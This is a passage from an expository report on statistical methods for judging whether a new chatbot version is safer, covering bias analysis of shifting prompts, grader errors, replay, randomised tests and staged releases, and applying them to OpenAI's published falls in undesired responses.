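Independent draws are the easiest to program, so an analyst can assume independence without noticing. This is not always the cautious choice. Even with a correlation of zero, the log prompt-mix factor in this example has a standard deviation of only about 0.54, below the 0.68 measured in replay. With a correlation of 0.8, the shares would need much wider distributions to reproduce changes as large as those in the GPT-5 record.

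The result also depends on the distribution for r. If its centre is 100 instead of 5,000, with the same relative spread, about 96% of draws favour GPT-5.2 even with independent shares, because the risky prompts then typically produce only a third of the harm.

### Where to centre the distribution

Centring the prompt-mix factor on 1 assumes that the new prompts were equally likely to be safer or riskier. This widens the interval without moving the median, but it may make little difference. In the coffee study, allowing for a hidden trait with no preferred direction only changed the interval from 1.66–4.55 to 1.64–4.59, yet later studies failed to reproduce the link between coffee and pancreatic cancer.

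Gustafson and McCandless had better grounds for assuming a direction for the bias from the study's choice of comparison group. Those people were hospital patients too, and their illnesses may have led them to give up coffee. Correcting for this with a distribution based on outside data about coffee and chronic illness lowered the odds ratio from 2.75 to 2.12, with an interval from 1.28 to 3.66, which still left an apparent effect. They suggest that several biases may have acted together, or that the original researchers had tested many associations and found one by chance.

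For chatbots, past measurements don't clearly show which direction to expect. The 18 measured factors have a geometric mean of 1.35, so the changes of prompts tended to raise the rates. If the analyst centres the distribution there and uses the spread of the logarithms around their mean, 0.61, the median model factor for non-violent wrongdoing falls from 0.56 to 0.41, and GPT-5.2 is safer in 91% of draws instead of 79%. But the 18 factors come from only two changes of traffic, so they are weak evidence of a lasting trend, and replay gave a factor of 0.88 for this category in December, which is in the opposite direction. Centring on 1 seems the better choice here, provided the analyst gives the reason.

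Specific knowledge should override the default centre. Suppose the company had banned a large group of fraudsters' accounts a week before the release. The new traffic would then probably contain fewer requests for help with fraud, so a centre of 0.8 might be reasonable. With a standard deviation of 0.4, the median model factor becomes 0.70 and the share of draws favouring the new version drops from 89% to 78%.

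Some analysts allow bias in only one direction. *The impossible confounder* (2025) tests whether a hidden trait could account for the apparent effectiveness of COVID-19 vaccines. Its simulations make the trait 1 to 10 times as common among vaccinated people and multiply their risk by a factor between 0.01 and 1. Every draw therefore either makes the vaccine look more effective than it is or has no effect. This is a sensible way to test whether confounding could explain a benefit, but a median corrected with these draws would be a pessimistic estimate of the benefit.

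### Adding the grader's errors

A second bias can enter the same simulation. Let h be the true harmful-output rate, c the share of harmful responses that the grader catches, and f the share of harmless responses that it wrongly flags. The measured rate m is then ch + f(1 − h), and solving for h gives

h = (m − f) / (c − f)

For rare harm, this is very nearly (m − f)/c. If the grader catches the same share of harm in both versions, c cancels from the ratio of their harm rates, but the false-alarm rate f doesn't, because it is subtracted from m.

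A grader that is right about 99.99% of harmless responses still wrongly flags 10 in every 100,000. If that applied to both versions, 13.6 of GPT-5.1's 23.6 flags per 100,000 would be genuine, as would 3.2 of GPT-5.2's 13.2. The ratio of GPT-5.2's rate to GPT-5.1's would then be 0.24 instead of the published 0.56, which would mean a much larger improvement. If instead the grader wrongly flagged 10.4 in 100,000 harmless responses from GPT-5.1 and none from GPT-5.2, the true rates would be equal.

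Measuring such a tiny f would take an enormous set of known harmless responses. Reading the responses the grader flagged is much less work. The samples contained only about 47 from GPT-5.1 and 26 from GPT-5.2, which people could read in a day or so. Missed harm is harder to measure. If the grader missed 5 harmful responses in every 100,000, even a perfect check of 10,000 unflagged responses would have only about a 39% chance of finding any.

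Suppose the company has made neither check. For each version, the analyst draws the share of flags that are genuine and the share of harm that the grader catches, each from a distribution with a mean of 80% and a 95% range from 52% to 97%. The analyst then multiplies the version's measured rate by the first share and divides it by the second. If there is no hidden difference in prompts, grader errors reduce the share of draws favouring GPT-5.2 from 99% to 92%. If the hidden difference has a standard deviation of 0.4, they reduce it from 89% to 84%, and the 95% interval becomes 0.18 to 1.7.

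Those draws are independent for the two versions, which probably exaggerates the uncertainty, since the same grader scored both. If its errors were exactly as common for each, they would cancel and the share would return to 89%. The order of the corrections also matters when the analyst draws f directly. The analyst has to subtract the false alarms before adjusting for prompts, because the grader judged the traffic that the new version actually received. With an f of 5 per 100,000 and a prompt-mix factor of 0.8, subtracting first correctly gives (13.2 − 5)/0.8, or 10.3, while adjusting for prompts first gives 13.2/0.8 − 5, or 11.5.

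Williams and colleagues describe their graders as validated but possibly imperfect. Keeping a grader fixed across releases takes some effort. OpenAI had changed its graders since the original GPT-5 system card, so it had to recompute GPT-5's results on the challenging prompts before comparing them with later models' results.

Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, measured how much a grader's instructions can change the harmful-output rate. Zhang collected responses from six models to the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, a public test set, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade them under 12 differently worded sets of instructions that all used the same definition of harm. DeepSeek V3's harmful-output rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% for the same responses. Changing only the surface wording, while keeping the same structure and way of addressing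 the grader, moved the rate by up to 20.1 percentage points.

The problem remains even when every model's rate is measured with the same wording. Under one set of instructions, GLM-5's rate was 1.73 times that of Claude Sonnet 4.6 (the grader was also one of the models tested), and under another it was 0.89 times. The logarithms of the 12 ratios, calculated here from Zhang's rates, have a standard deviation of about 0.2. This is less than the 0.33 implied by the invented grading errors above, but large enough to reverse a close comparison. DeepSeek V3 stayed the least safe in almost all of Zhang's resamples, but the order of the two safest models, GPT-4.1 and MiniMax M2, depended on the wording in about half of them.

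The effect also varied by topic, from 39.6 points for copyright to none for harassment, where the grader found no harm under any wording. Zhang has no human labels for these responses, so the results don't show which wording is best. The study also doesn't cover ordinary traffic, where harm is thousands of times rarer and false alarms make up more of the responses graded harmful. An analyst can still use a similar design, grading both versions under several reasonable wordings and drawing one wording at random in each round of the simulation.

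### How a Bayesian analysis differs

A full Bayesian analysis gives every unknown, including the model effect, a prior distribution and uses Bayes' theorem to give more weight to combinations of values that make the observed counts likely. Monte Carlo analysis draws the bias parameters from their stated distributions without updating those distributions from the data. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* (2005) gives three conditions under which Monte Carlo results have an approximately Bayesian meaning: the simulation includes sampling error, the estimate uses the data about as efficiently as possible, and the data contain no information about the bias parameters.

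In the coffee example with a hidden trait, the two methods nearly agreed, with intervals of 1.64 to 4.59 for Monte Carlo and 1.69 to 4.79 for the Bayesian analysis. McCandless and Gustafson (2017) later compared the methods in *A comparison of Bayesian and Monte Carlo sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounding*. Kawabata, Major-Smith and colleagues (2024) review such comparisons in *Accounting for bias due to outcome data missing not at random* and conclude that Monte Carlo is a good approximation if the stated distributions contain only values that are plausible given the data. Otherwise, its intervals can be too wide or too narrow.

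Kawabata and colleagues then ran their own simulations, modelled on a British health study in which most people's outcomes were missing. When the analyst had fairly accurate and precise information about the bias, Monte Carlo did as well as the Bayesian method. When the analyst had very little such information, the Bayesian method still removed most of the bias, but Monte Carlo did no better than methods that ignored the bias. The 95% intervals from those methods contained the true value only 7% to 48% of the time.

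The two methods disagree about harmful outputs when the analysis allows for false alarms. Suppose the analyst thinks that f is the same for both versions and could be anything from 0 to 20 per 100,000. About a third of the draws exceed GPT-5.2's measured rate of 13.2 and imply a negative rate of harmful outputs, which is impossible, so the measured rates contain information about f. Gustafson and McCandless found the same thing in the coffee study when they allowed for misreported consumption. Nearly everyone had reported drinking coffee, which would be hard to explain if many coffee drinkers had failed to report it. The data therefore ruled out some error rates that had seemed plausible beforehand.

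A common fix is to discard the impossible draws. In the example, this lowers the average f from 10 to 6.6. The analyst is then no longer using the distribution stated at the start and should disclose how many draws were discarded. Discarding draws is also a crude substitute for Bayes' theorem. An f of 16 per 100,000 would produce 32 false alarms on average in 200,000 responses, but it would produce 26 or fewer about one time in six. A Bayesian analysis would give that value less weight without excluding it.

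Very wide distributions for the hidden prompt differences can also produce impossible draws. For example, GPT-5.1's rate is 23.6 per 100,000. If a draw has one risky prompt in 10,000 and r equal to a million, the model would have to respond harmfully to more than 200% of risky prompts. A simple safeguard is to check each draw for implied rates below zero or above 100%.

The other disagreement is about the model effect. The Monte Carlo calculation in effect treats every size of model effect as equally plausible beforehand, so the median stays at 0.56. A Bayesian analyst might point out that updates rarely change a rate by a factor of 10, and that model factors varied about as much as prompt-mix factors in the replay data. Suppose this analyst gives the log model factor a normal distribution centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.6, and keeps 0.68 for the prompts. The median model factor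 then becomes 0.79, the 95% interval becomes 0.32 to 1.9, and the probability that GPT-5.2 is safer falls from 79% to 70%.

The change makes sense because, if models and prompts usually move rates by similar amounts, a large observed fall probably comes partly from each. Replay put the model factor at 0.73, closer to the Bayesian median than to the Monte Carlo one, but this is weak confirmation because it is a single case that also helped set the distributions. Monte Carlo is much easier to run and explain, and it is adequate for a single prompt-mix factor as long as nobody reads the 79% as the probability that the new version is safer. The Bayesian version is worth the extra work when the model includes grading error or the biases are only vaguely known.

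### Does the interval only disguise a guess?

The 79% depends on a standard deviation taken from two changes of traffic and on a centre of 1 that the analyst chose, so a sceptic can fairly object that it looks like a measurement. Running ten million draws instead of 100,000 would make the figure more precise but no more accurate. Lash, Ahern and colleagues (2021), in *Bias Analysis Gone Bad*, warn that researchers unfamiliar with these methods may misuse them, in most cases probably unintentionally.

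The usual reply is that leaving the bias out is also a guess. The algorithm produces the conventional interval of 0.35 to 0.90 when every prompt-mix factor is exactly 1 and the grader never errs. That is a bad guess for chatbots, since 12 of the 18 measured factors lay outside the range from 1/1.25 to 1.25. A written caveat about changing traffic does not fix the interval because, as Gustafson and McCandless observe, readers have no set way to turn a caveat into a wider interval.

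Greenland was concerned that informal judgements about bias often fail when standard errors are small, as they can be with production logs. With unlimited conversations and the same two rates, the conventional analysis would leave no doubt that GPT-5.2 was safer. But with a standard deviation of 0.68 for the prompts, the share of draws in which GPT-5.2 was safer would rise only from 79% to 80%.

Epidemiologists faced a similar decision about power lines. By the early 2000s, more than a dozen studies had linked strong electromagnetic fields at home to childhood leukaemia, with risk ratios of around 1.7. Pooling them gave an interval of about 1.3 to 2.3, and some groups called for costly measures such as moving the lines. *Good practices for quantitative bias analysis* (Lash, Fox and colleagues, 2014) reports that a probabilistic analysis of the biases produced intervals that easily included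 no effect. Those intervals also included effects too large to fit the disease records, so some of the draws were implausible. The analysis was still a better guide than the pooled interval, which made a doubtful link look well established.

The bias is therefore worth modelling, at least where replay has shown that prompts change, but the sceptic is right that a single headline percentage implies too much certainty. Lash, Fox and colleagues recommend a sensitivity analysis of the bias analysis itself, along with published code and reasons for rejecting other distributions. For the fall in non-violent wrongdoing, this can be done by finding the break-even spread, the largest standard deviation of the log prompt-mix factor at which at least 95% of draws still favour GPT-5.2. It is about 0.25, which would keep 95% of prompt-mix factors within a factor of 1.65 of no change. At least seven of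 the 18 measured factors fell outside that range.

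## What can replay, random assignment and staged release settle?

The Monte Carlo results were so uncertain because nobody had controlled which prompts each version received. A developer can control this by replaying the same stored conversations through both versions, randomly assigning users to a version, or releasing the new version to one group of users before the rest. Each design removes some hidden differences and leaves others.

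### Letting chance choose the version

If a company assigns users to versions at random, the two groups have on average the same intentions, vulnerabilities and account histories, including features the company doesn't log. Both versions also run during the same weeks, so a war or a school holiday affects both groups equally. The company can then estimate the ratio of the two harmful-output rates without Λ, although sampling and grading errors remain.

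*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes tests of this kind. The developers randomly select a small fraction of eligible VS Code users and split them equally between a candidate model and the production model. The results apply only to eligible users during the test. Each candidate also has its own client settings, so the test measures the combined effect of the model and its settings. The paper does not directly compare its final model with the original baseline, because they belong to different phases of testing. A series of chatbot releases has the same problem if one test compares versions 1 and 2 in spring and another compares versions 2 and 3 in autumn, because no test has compared versions 1 and 3 on the same population.

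Random assignment balances the versions on average, but a single test can still be badly unbalanced if a few people produce most of the harmful responses. Suppose the 200 harmful responses in a test come from 20 accounts with 10 each, and the versions behave identically. About one time in four, chance will split those accounts 13 to 7 or more unevenly, which makes one version look at least 1.86 times as harmful as the other. If the 200 responses came from 200 different accounts, a split of 130 to 70 would almost never happen. The analyst should therefore treat accounts as the unit of analysis, as in the bootstrap.

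Even without such heavy users, a randomised test would need about 800,000 conversations per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the model factor of 0.73 that replay gave for non-violent wrongdoing.

The company can also randomise conversations instead of users. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) did this to compare designs of a software agent. One person could get several variants, but a reopened conversation kept its original variant. Randomising by conversation spreads each heavy user's conversations over both versions, but users then react to a mixture of versions that they would not see after a full release.

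For example, suppose the old version complies with 40% of requests for forbidden material and the new one with 20%, and everyone who gets a refusal tries once more in a new conversation. If the company randomises conversations, first attempts and retries both split evenly between the versions, so the new version's rate is half the old one's. But if everyone had the new version, more people would get a refusal and retry. For every 100 people making these requests, the old version would produce 40 + 24 = 64 harmful responses and the new one 20 + 16 = 36. A full release would cut harmful responses by 44%, not 50%. Randomising users would give the correct 44%, as long as people stayed with their assigned version. If everyone who got a refusal opened a second account and the company assigned it at random, the test would give 50% again.

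If the chatbot remembers earlier sessions, the old version's replies on Monday can also affect what the new version writes on Tuesday. *A Two-armed Bandit Framework for A/B Testing* (2025) calls such delayed influences carryover effects and notes that traditional methods typically assume there are none. It also notes that online experiments usually last only a few weeks, so they may miss slower changes in how people use a new version.

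### Replaying the same history

Replay gives each model version the same prompts, so hidden differences between prompts cannot affect the comparison. It also exposes no users to an untested model. But it stops after one reply, while an experiment that randomises users includes what they do next, such as rephrasing a request or giving up. Replay also cannot include prompts that people will send in future, which is why it forecast the wrong direction of change for sexual content under GPT-5.2.

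A company can combine replay and random assignment to measure how users adapt. In the invented example given earlier, the new version was safer on any given prompt but wrote better fiction, which led users to darker stories. Suppose the company randomises users and finds rates of 30 per 100,000 for the old version and 32 for the new one. It then replays the old group's conversations with the new version and gets a rate of 24. The next-response effect is 24 − 30 = −6 and the total effect is 32 − 30 = +2, so adaptation must have added 8. Outside events cannot explain the 8, because both groups were active in the same weeks.

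Replay is harder when the model uses tools. A stored conversation does not preserve the files, web pages and accounts that the tools could reach at the time, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model imitate the tools, using about 120,000 coding sessions from OpenAI employees. A judge based on GPT-5.4 then had to pick the real continuation from a pair in which the other was simulated. It picked the simulation 11.6% of the time at first, and 49.5% of the time, about as often as if it were guessing, when the simulator could consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only network services. The original session is less helpful when the new model acts very differently from the old one, so the simulation may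 be least reliable where the versions differ most.

### When the transcript does not show the harm

Replay can produce a model's reply but cannot measure the reply's effect on the reader, which matters when the harm depends on who the reader is. Jin and Syrgkanis address this by combining three sources of data: a large log of users who chose their own model, a small experiment that assigned models at random, and a simulator that reruns any model on stored inputs. They prove that the experiment and the simulator together are enough to calculate the average outcome under each model.

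Let x be the stored input, m the reply and u the user's unrecorded state. Let r(x, m) be the average outcome in the experiment when reply m follows input x. The average outcome of model a on input x is then

q(x, a) = the average of r(x, m) over the replies m that the simulator draws from model a

Averaging q over the inputs gives the model's overall value.

In an invented example, everyone asks the same question about medication, and the reply is either detailed or cautious. One user in ten is vulnerable. A detailed reply harms 41% of vulnerable users and 1% of the others, while a cautious reply harms 1% of either group. The experiment does not record who is vulnerable, but in it detailed replies harm 5% of people and cautious ones 1%. The simulator then shows how often each model gives a detailed reply.

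| Model | Detailed replies | Harm, from the experiment and simulator | Harm in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 60% | 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 1% = 3.4% | 2.2% |
| New | 20% | 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 1% = 1.8% | 3.4% |

The new model is safer but looks more harmful in the log because 30% of the people who chose it are vulnerable, compared with 5% of those who chose the old one. Adjusting for the text of the reply does not solve this. Across both models, detailed replies harm only 3.8% of the people in the log who receive them, instead of 5%, because vulnerable people tend to avoid the old model, which writes most of the detailed replies.

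Jin and Syrgkanis's proof uses five assumptions. One is that the experiment assigns models at random, so the user's state doesn't influence the choice of model. Another is that the reply depends only on the input, the model and the model's own randomness. Together, these two mean that among people who send the same input in the experiment, those who receive a detailed reply are no more vulnerable than those who receive a cautious one, which makes r(x, m) a fair score. A third is that a given reply affects a given person in the same way inside and outside the experiment, so the score also applies to ordinary use.

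The fourth assumption is that the simulator produces replies with the same probabilities as the deployed model, and that those replies are of kinds that occurred in the experiment, because other kinds have no score. Finally, the experiment's inputs must come from the target population, so that averaging over them gives each model's value for that population.

The proof never uses the log, so the result holds however confounded the log is. For the same reason, a larger log cannot replace the experiment. It can only reduce random error, for example by helping to learn which features of a reply tend to go with good outcomes. Jin and Syrgkanis tested this with 20 summarisation systems and 48 news articles. They built artificial logs and experiments from stored summaries that a language model had scored between 0 and 1. With 20 randomised outcomes, using only the experiment to pick a system for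 each article gave an average score 0.0170 points below that of the best choice. Adding a log of 2,000 entries cut this loss to 0.0128. With 200 randomised outcomes, the loss from using the experiment alone was 0.0121, slightly lower than with the methods that used the log.

An experiment with 200 outcomes would be too small to measure rare harms. At a rate of 30 harmful outcomes per 100,000, about 94% of such experiments would contain none.

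The result also fails for multi-round conversations. If m is the whole exchange instead of one reply, it depends on the user as well as the model. Determined users rephrase after a refusal where casual users give up, so two people who open with the same words can end up with different replies. Exchanges with many harmful replies would then come mostly from determined users, and r(x, m) would mix the effect of the replies with differences between users. Treating each reply separately, with the full history as its input, restores the assumption but gives only the next-response effect. Jin and Syrgkanis still advise companies to confirm deployment decisions with live randomised tests.

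When a grader can label the harm from the transcript alone, the score r(x, m) is the grader's label, so no experiment is needed to learn it and the user's hidden state cannot affect it. Replay and a fixed grader are then enough to measure the next-response effect, if the simulator matches production and the stored prompts represent the target population. This is why OpenAI's replay could separate model effects from prompt effects for forbidden content without randomly assigning users to models.

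### Releasing to one group first

A staged release gives some users the new version while others wait. The waiting group can serve as the unchanged traffic in a difference-in-differences analysis, as in these invented figures.

| Harmful responses per 100,000 | April (both groups have the old version) | May (the first group has the new version) |
|---|---|---|
| First group | 30 | 36 |
| Waiting group | 20 | 30 |

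The first group's rate rose by 20%, to 36, while the waiting group's rose by 50% with no change of model. If the first group's rate would also have risen by 50% under the old version, it would have reached 45, so the new version lowered it by a fifth. The comparison removes the effect of hidden differences that stay constant, such as one group always sending riskier prompts, and of changes that affect both groups alike, but not of changes that affect only one group.

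The analyst also has to choose between ratios and differences. Using differences, the waiting group's rate rose by 10 per 100,000, so the first group's rate would have reached 40 without the new version, which lowered it by 4. Both methods show an improvement here, but if the first group's rate had reached 42, ratios would show a 7% improvement and differences a deterioration of 2 per 100,000. Ratios are more natural for prompt changes because a prompt-mix factor multiplies the rate. The analyst should choose the method before seeing the result.

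Real releases often lack a suitable waiting group. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced an updated model for paying users and a different new model for free users on the same day, so neither group could serve as an unchanged comparison. GPT-6 Astra was released in stages. According to Gulf News' *New GPT-6 Astra model promises powerful automation with tighter safeguards*, some cybersecurity customers got it first and other paying customers were to follow, while users on the free tier and the cheapest plan would not get it. Cybersecurity customers presumably ask about hacking far more than other people, and news of a major software flaw could change their prompts without affecting anyone else's. A company can avoid this problem by choosing the first group at random, which makes the staged release a randomised experiment until the waiting group gets the new model.

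Without randomisation, the analysis relies on parallel trends, the assumption that both groups' rates would have changed alike under the old version. Rambachan and Roth (2022), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, replace this assumption with a limit on how far the trends may diverge. One version of the limit assumes that the divergence after the release is at most M̄ times the largest divergence between consecutive periods before it, where M̄ is a sensitivity parameter.

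Suppose that from March to April the first group's rate stayed at 30 while the waiting group's fell from 22 to 20, so the trends diverged by a factor of 1.1. If M̄ is 1, they could diverge by up to the same factor again in May, in either direction, and the model factor lies between 0.73 and 0.88. If M̄ is 2, the limit doubles on a log scale, which allows a factor of 1.21 and a range from 0.66 to 0.97. The break-even M̄, at which the range reaches 1 (no model effect), is about 2.3. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) interprets the method the same way. In its example, the later divergence would have to be twice the largest earlier one to overturn a positive effect.

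Rambachan and Roth suggest M̄ when the trends diverge because of shocks, such as news events, that are of similar size before and after the change. For gradual changes, such as a slow shift in who uses the product, they instead limit how much the slope of the divergence can change from one period to the next. If the slope cannot change, the first group's rate would have grown by another 10% relative to the waiting group's and reached 49.5, which gives a model factor of 0.73. If the monthly factor of divergence can change by a factor of up to 1.1, the model factor is between 0.66 and 0.80.

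*Beyond Pretrends* (2026) allows the limit to depend on the average earlier divergence instead of the largest. This gives a narrower range for the same multiplier, but it is hard to justify for a launch, because divergence in quiet months is already a weak guide to divergence at a launch.

An announcement before the release can also distort the comparison. If people in the first group save their difficult requests for the new version, their April rate will be unusually low, and the rise in May will make the new version look more harmful than it is. Fenaroli (2026), in *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations*, derives bounds that allow for both anticipation and diverging trends.

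Sampling error makes the estimates of earlier trends imprecise. If each monthly rate in the example came from 500,000 conversations, the 95% interval for the model factor of 0.8 would run from about 0.57 to 1.12, even if the trends were perfectly parallel. The interval for the earlier divergence of 1.1 would run from 0.77 to 1.57. A test would therefore find no significant divergence, even though the data would be compatible with a true divergence of 1.5. Rambachan and Roth warn that such tests often have low power, and they propose confidence intervals that account for uncertainty about the earlier trends.

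A related design needs no waiting group. *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* (Tribbia, 2026) proposes using the fact that a single model version improves some tasks more than others. If an update improves coding more than writing, people who mostly write code see a larger improvement than people who mostly write prose. Comparing the two groups can help separate the effect of the update from press coverage and seasonal demand that affect everyone. On synthetic data with a known effect, the estimator recovered 81% to 88% of that effect, and about 102% after a correction for errors in measuring what people use the model for. It recovered only 62% when it used people's current activities instead of their habits before the release.

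Tribbia validated the method only on synthetic data, and the outcome was product usage, not harm. Applying it to harmful outputs would require assuming that nothing else made coders' and writers' prompts become riskier at different rates.

### Carrying a clean result to other users

Suppose a randomised test among paying users finds harmful-output rates of 30 per 100,000 for the old version and 24 per 100,000 for the new one, and the company wants to know what would happen among free users. It can standardise the result to free users' recorded mix of topics and languages. But paying and free users may still differ in hidden ways, and randomising the versions among paying users does not remove those differences.

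The exponential-tilt model describes such a difference as a shift in the odds of harm. It assumes that, among prompts with the same recorded values, the odds of a harmful response in the target population are t times the odds in the test. If p is the rate in the test, the target rate is

tp / (tp + 1 − p)

Miao, Zhao and Kang (2024), in *Transporting causal effects from a randomized trial without "transportability"*, use this model with a separate t for each arm of a trial. When harm is rare, the denominator is almost 1, so t in effect multiplies the rate. If t is 2 for both versions, the rates among free users are 60 and 48. The new version's rate is still a fifth lower, and the absolute reduction has doubled from 6 to 12. But if t is 2 for the old version and 2.5 for the new one, both rates are 60 and the improvement disappears. For rare harm, whether the improvement carries over therefore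 depends on the ratio of the new version's t to the old version's, and in this example the ratio must be below 1.25.

The test data do not determine t. Steingrimsson, Robertson and Dahabreh (2023), in *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models*, face the same problem when they estimate how well a prediction model would perform in a new population. They choose the range of t by asking which overall rates of the outcome would be plausible there. A chatbot company can estimate t for the old version from its logs, because free users already have that version. If their logged rate is 60 after standardisation, t is 2. The new version's t is still unknown, and it will differ from 2 if free users send more of the prompts that the new version handles unusually well or badly.

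Small hidden differences matter most when the effect in the test is close to zero. A trial with almost 2 million registered voters in five American states found that digital advertisements against Donald Trump did not change turnout in 2020. Miao and colleagues asked whether the same would have been true in Georgia. They found no effect in any county when they adjusted for recorded demographics, but when they allowed for slight hidden differences, they found significant effects that were positive in some counties and negative in others. If turnout is 60% with or without the advertisements, a t of 1.01 in the advertisement group alone adds 0.24 percentage points. Similarly, if two chatbot versions are equally safe in a test, a small difference between their values of t would make one safer than the other among other users.

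Huang provides a method for features that nobody recorded but that change the size of the effect. The analyst first weights the trial's participants to resemble the target population on the recorded features. The bias that remains is

ρ × √(var(w) × R²/(1 − R²) × σ²)

Here var(w) is the variance of those weights. The ideal weights would include the missing feature, and R² is the share of their variation that comes from the error in the actual weights. ρ is the correlation between that error and the treatment's effect on each person, and σ² is the variance of those effects. R² lies between 0 and 1, ρ lies between −1 and 1, and the data give an upper limit for σ², so an analyst can try every combination.

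In Huang's example, a job-training programme raised the earnings of women in Omaha by about $1,110. Weighting the 636 women there to resemble 5,466 at 15 other sites increases the estimate to $1,360. The weights might omit motivation, but this would cause little bias if weighting on education and past earnings already balanced it, or if training helped motivated and unmotivated women equally.

The formula gives very wide limits for rare harm. With rates of 30 and 24 per 100,000, σ² can be as high as 0.00054. If the weights have a variance of 0.25 and R² is 0.1, the bias could reach 387 per 100,000, compared with an estimated improvement of 6. A correlation of 0.016 would erase that improvement, and nobody could confidently rule out a correlation that small. Huang's method is better suited to common outcomes, such as failures on a deliberately difficult test set.

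The problem is much easier if the test recorded the important feature and only the data on the target population lack it. This could happen if participants let the company classify their prompts as ordinary or risky, while business customers did not. In *Sensitivity analyses for effect modifiers not observed in the target population* (2018), Nguyen, Ackerman and colleagues estimate from the trial how the effect varies with the feature, then try a range of values for the feature's average in the target population.

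The uneven version from the first invented example lowers the rate by 9 per 100,000 on ordinary prompts and raises it by 291 per 100,000 on risky ones. If s is the share of risky prompts among business customers, the version changes their rate by −9 + 300s per 100,000. An analyst who thinks s is between 1% and 5% gets a range from −6 to +6, with no effect at 3%. A company may not know the exact share, but it can discuss a figure like 3% with its customers more easily than a correlation of 0.016.

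The calculation assumes that the test included both kinds of prompt and the effect on each kind is the same for business customers as for the participants. When other features are known for both groups, Nguyen and colleagues also suggest first weighting the participants to match the customers on those features. In their simulations, this weighting protected against some mistakes in the model of the effect but made the estimates less precise.

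## What can an outsider conclude from published rates?

Most people who read that a chatbot has become safer have only the percentages that someone chose to publish. They have no stored conversations to replay and cannot control who gets which version. Three comparisons published between October 2025 and January 2026 held different things fixed, so they differ in how much a reader can learn from them. The sensitivity calculations below are new, and none of the organisations involved has endorsed them.

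### OpenAI's falls of 65% to 80%

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model, to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares the updated model with the version released on 15 August. Undesired responses fell by 65% both in difficult conversations about mental health and in those about self-harm and suicide, and by about 80% for emotional reliance (unhealthy attachment to the chatbot). These estimates come from production traffic, so the two versions answered different prompts.

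A fall of 65% leaves 0.35 of the old rate. A change in prompts alone could explain that fall only if it lowered the rate by a factor of 1/0.35, or about 2.9. An 80% fall would require a factor of 5. Of the 18 prompt-mix factors measured between later GPT-5 releases, seven lowered the rate, and the largest reduction was by a factor of 1.9. Only two of the 18 were as large as 2.9, but both raised the rate, and neither reached 5.

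If the change of prompts moved the rates by at most a factor of 2, the October version's rate on August's prompts would be at least 30% lower than the August version's where the reported fall was 65%, and at least 60% lower for emotional reliance, where it was 80%. In a Monte Carlo analysis using the spread of the 18 measured factors, the October version does better in about 94% of draws for a fall of 65% and 99% for a fall of 80%, before allowing for sampling error. The change of prompts is therefore much less likely to explain these falls than to explain the 44% fall in non-violent wrongdoing.

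The 18 factors are an imperfect basis for comparison, because they come from the Thinking models and none of them concerns emotional reliance. Williams and colleagues report that the production rate for that category later rose from 12.6 per 100,000 under GPT-5.2 to 32.1 under GPT-5.4. Replay had forecast 10.6, which was too low by a factor of 3. Some of that error may come from the replay system, since prompts changed GPT-5.4's rates by a factor of at most about 2.5. Even so, a factor of 5 would be well outside the record, while 2.9 would be only slightly outside it.

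OpenAI published no counts for these falls, so outsiders can't calculate a sampling interval. If the 65% fall came from 20 undesired responses in one sample and 7 in another of the same size, the 95% interval would run from a fall of 17% to a fall of 85%. With 2,000 and 700 undesired responses, it would run from 62% to 68%. At the 17% end of the wider interval, the break-even factor would be about 1.2 instead of 2.9, and most of the measured factors exceed 1.2.

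OpenAI's wording suggests that the denominator for the mental health figure is difficult conversations about mental health, not all conversations. If so, the rate would depend on how difficult those conversations are, but not on how many people bring up such problems. The denominator for the other two figures is unclear.

### What else changed between August and October

OpenAI also began rerouting sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, and it expanded access to crisis hotlines. It attributes the 65% figure for self-harm to the improved model and the additional safeguards together, so the figure does not estimate the effect of the model alone. Rerouting can reduce a service's overall rate even if every model stays the same. Suppose half of all difficult conversations go to a model that responds badly 30% of the time and half to one that does so 10% of the time. Sending every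 conversation to the second model would lower the overall rate from 20% to 10%.

For a figure that covers only the updated model, rerouting instead changes which conversations that model receives, as does users' own choice of model. *Amid Lawsuits, OpenAI Says It Will Retire “Reckless” Model Linked to Deaths* (Dupré, 2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it after protests from people who were attached to it. By January 2026, only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day, but that share is similar in size to the roughly 0.15% of users who, by OpenAI's estimate, showed signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT in a given week. If many of the most attached users moved back to GPT-4o, GPT-5's rate for emotional reliance could have fallen noticeably without any update. To produce the whole 80% drop, though, their departure would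 have had to remove four in every five undesired responses.

Published rates can also change because the method of finding sensitive conversations changes. OpenAI defines these conversations and the desired responses in detailed guides it calls taxonomies. It acknowledges that when such conversations are rare, small differences in measurement can greatly affect the results, and that detecting enough of them means tolerating false alarms. For example, a detector might find 500 difficult conversations and 500 harmless ones. If the model responds badly in 100 of the difficult ones, the rate is 10%. If a broader detector finds the same 500 difficult conversations and 2,000 harmless ones, the rate drops to 4%, a fall of 60% with no change in the model or the users.

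OpenAI's wording suggests that it judged both versions by the same taxonomies, which would avoid this problem. But the company warns that "future measurements may not be directly comparable to past ones". Georgetown Law (2025) criticised OpenAI for not describing its method in detail or committing to regular updates.

Steven Adler, who used to lead product safety at OpenAI, called the announcement a "great first step" but objected that it gave the prevalence of mental health issues without rates from the previous few months, as quoted in Futurism's *Move Fast and Break Teens*. For example, OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages contained signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. The same estimate for August would have shown outsiders whether such messages had become more or less common between the two versions, a difference that was otherwise hidden from them.

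### Fixed tests and clinicians' ratings

OpenAI also tested both versions on the same difficult conversations, so different prompts can't explain a difference in those results. It separately asked clinicians to compare the October version with GPT-4o.

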